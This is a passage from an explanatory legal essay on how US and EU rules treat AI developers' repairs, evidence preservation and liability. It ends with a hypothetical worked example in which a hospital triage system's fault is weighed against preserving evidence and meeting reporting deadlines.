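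A developer may also hesitate to repair a system because the repair looks like an admission of fault. If Tesla improved Autopilot a month after a crash, the victim's lawyer would want to tell the jury that the change shows the company knew the old version was defective. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, largely prevents this. When someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning.

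The rule against using a later repair to prove fault has two justifications. A repair is weak evidence of fault, because people also improve things that were reasonably safe and learn from accidents nobody could have foreseen. Excluding the evidence also removes a reason to leave a danger in place, though it is doubtful how much this matters for a company with millions of users. In 1974, the California Supreme Court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would forgo an improvement and risk many more lawsuits just to avoid creating evidence for one trial. It therefore refused to apply the state's version of the rule to claims of strict liability, in which the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. A developer sued in a California state court may have less protection than one sued in a federal court in the same state.

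Under Rule 407, a lawyer can still use a repair as evidence to contradict a witness, or to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. The rule also covers only repairs made after the injury in the case. If a developer patches a model in March, a person injured in February cannot use the patch to prove a defect, but the rule doesn't stop a person injured in April from doing so.

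Courts have generally let juries see a company's investigation of an accident even when they exclude evidence of the repair that followed. A candid root-cause report can therefore hurt a company more in court than the patch. Some companies put their lawyers in charge of the investigation so they can claim its findings are confidential. This secrecy could slow learning across the industry, though a jury deciding who was at fault needs to know what the company found.

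The rule prevents a repair from being used as evidence of fault, but it does not protect a developer that erases the old version while installing the new one. It also does not limit regulators, so NHTSA could still demand Tesla's reasons for the emergency-light update.

### Rule 37(e): when electronic evidence is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have kept because it expected or was already in a lawsuit. A court applying the rule goes through these steps:

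- It asks whether the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information.
- It checks whether the information is truly lost, or whether the parties can restore it or get it from somewhere else.
- If the loss harms the other side's case, it can order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.
- Only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence can the court tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party.

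A developer that installs a patch but archives the old version has not lost anything under this rule. A developer that overwrites its only copy of the old version a week after a death would have to explain why saving it was not a reasonable step. The duty to preserve can apply even if no one has sent a preservation notice.

Because the rule requires intent, it is lenient towards carelessness. Before 2015, some federal courts let juries presume that data a company had lost through negligence would have hurt its case. The drafters ended this because the lost data could just as well have helped the company, and because fear of the penalty led businesses to store enormous amounts of useless material. For chatbots, storing more data also raises privacy concerns. A court, for example, made OpenAI keep chats that its users had deleted.

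However, an injured person can rarely prove what a company intended. In the Key Largo case, the victims recovered the recording but still could not persuade the judge that Tesla had withheld it wilfully. The rule also has no effect unless someone sues, whereas an aircraft operator must preserve a wreck even if nobody sues.

### The EU's new liability rules

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone with a plausible injury claim can ask the court for a disclosure order, within limits that protect trade secrets. The injured person does not have to prove bad intent, though the company can still try to rebut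 the presumption.

The duty covers evidence the developer has at its disposal, so a developer that has already deleted the evidence may escape the presumption. National courts will have to decide whether it can. They should be reluctant to allow this, because a developer would then do better by destroying a log than by refusing to hand it over.

The Directive also makes developers responsible for longer. Under the older law, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still within the manufacturer's control. This rule resembles the duty to act that Peck predicted for American law. A manufacturer that offers a repair the owner never installs may be able to argue that the defect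 was outside its control.

European courts can treat some repairs as evidence of a defect, unlike American federal courts under Rule 407. A product isn't defective merely because its maker later released a better version or an update, but courts must take into account any recall or similar safety measure when deciding whether it was defective. A company may therefore find it safer to describe a repair as a routine improvement than to declare a recall. US and Chinese recall rules try to prevent this kind of concealment. A judge could reduce that incentive by looking at what the repair did and what prompted it, and giving little weight to what the company called it.

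### A worked example: a triage system and a death

Suppose a developer runs a triage system on its own servers for 50 hospitals in one EU country. The system ranks emergency patients by urgency, and nurses can overrule it. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, a hospital finds that a patient the system had marked as low-risk has died of sepsis in the waiting room. The hospital phones the developer. The figures that follow are invented.

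Together the hospitals see 300 emergency patients an hour. The developer estimates from a first look at the logs that the system wrongly marks one patient in 1,000 as low-risk, or 0.3 an hour. Nurses catch most of these mistakes, but one in 15 of the wrongly marked patients dies or suffers serious injury. The fault causes about 0.02 serious harms an hour, or one every 50 hours.

A snapshot of the running system, including its working memory, takes 30 minutes, and a complete copy of the servers' disks takes 12 hours. The expected harm from leaving patients on the faulty system during copying is the hourly rate of harm multiplied by the time the copy takes. The table also includes a much worse fault, which causes two serious harms an hour, and the two minutes needed to reroute patients to an older version.

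| Expected serious harms while waiting | Reroute first (2 minutes) | Snapshot first (30 minutes) | Complete copy first (12 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milder fault, 0.02 an hour | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Severe fault, 2 an hour | 0.07 | 1 | 24 |

Switching the system off immediately would avoid this harm but clear the working memory. Suppose there is a 10% chance that engineers need that memory to find the fault, and that if they don't find it, the fault will come back and seriously harm one more patient. Losing the memory would then cause an expected 0.1 serious harms.

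With the milder fault, the developer should take the snapshot first, because waiting half an hour loses 0.01 and saves 0.1. It should not wait for the complete copy, which loses 0.24. With the severe fault, waiting even for the snapshot loses ten times as much as it saves, so the developer should stop the system first and accept losing what the snapshot would have saved.

On Monday morning, the developer does not know which fault it is dealing with. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of the severe one, the average rate is about 0.22 serious harms an hour, so waiting half an hour leads to 0.11 serious harms on average. That is slightly more than the memory is worth. The developer is therefore justified in stopping first even if it thinks the severe fault is fairly unlikely.

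The calculation assumes that the hospitals can manage safely without the system. If out-of-practice nurses would cause 0.05 serious harms an hour, switching off the system would be worse than leaving it running with the milder fault. The developer could then leave it on and ask nurses to recheck every patient it marks as low-risk. Nurses should start these rechecks at once in any case, since they also lower the risk during the snapshot. Patients in the waiting room have not agreed to run a risk for the sake of an investigation, so the developer should be able to show that it did what it could to protect them.

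Rerouting removes most of the dilemma. The developer sends new patients to last month's version and keeps the faulty one running with no patients. Its memory stays intact, and engineers can spend 12 hours copying the disks without endangering anyone. This works only if the older version is still installed and doesn't have the same fault. The developer can quickly check for the fault by running the older version on the dead patient's data and a few hundred recent cases. It should also record when each hospital switched, so that investigators know which version assessed which patient.

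The Commission's draft counts configuration changes as possible alterations, so the developer should email the authority when it reroutes the patients. If the system doesn't meet the Act's accuracy requirements, Article 20 also requires the developer to inform the other 49 hospitals.

The Act leaves some doubt about whether the time limit runs from the moment the hospital knew or the moment the developer knew, so a careful developer counts from the earlier one:

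| Step | Date in March 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| Hospital informs the developer | Within 24 hours under the draft, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 7 |
| Report of a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, if there was one | Wednesday 8 |
| Report of the death | Thursday 16 |
| Report if the patient had survived with serious injuries | Tuesday 21 |
| Authority takes measures | Within seven days of receiving the report |

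The developer already suspects a link on Monday, so it should send an incomplete report that day rather than wait until the 16th. If the triage system also counts as a medical device, as much software of this kind does, the developer reports the death to the medical device authority under that sector's law, also within ten days. A developer unsure which law applies could send the same short report to both authorities on Monday afternoon.
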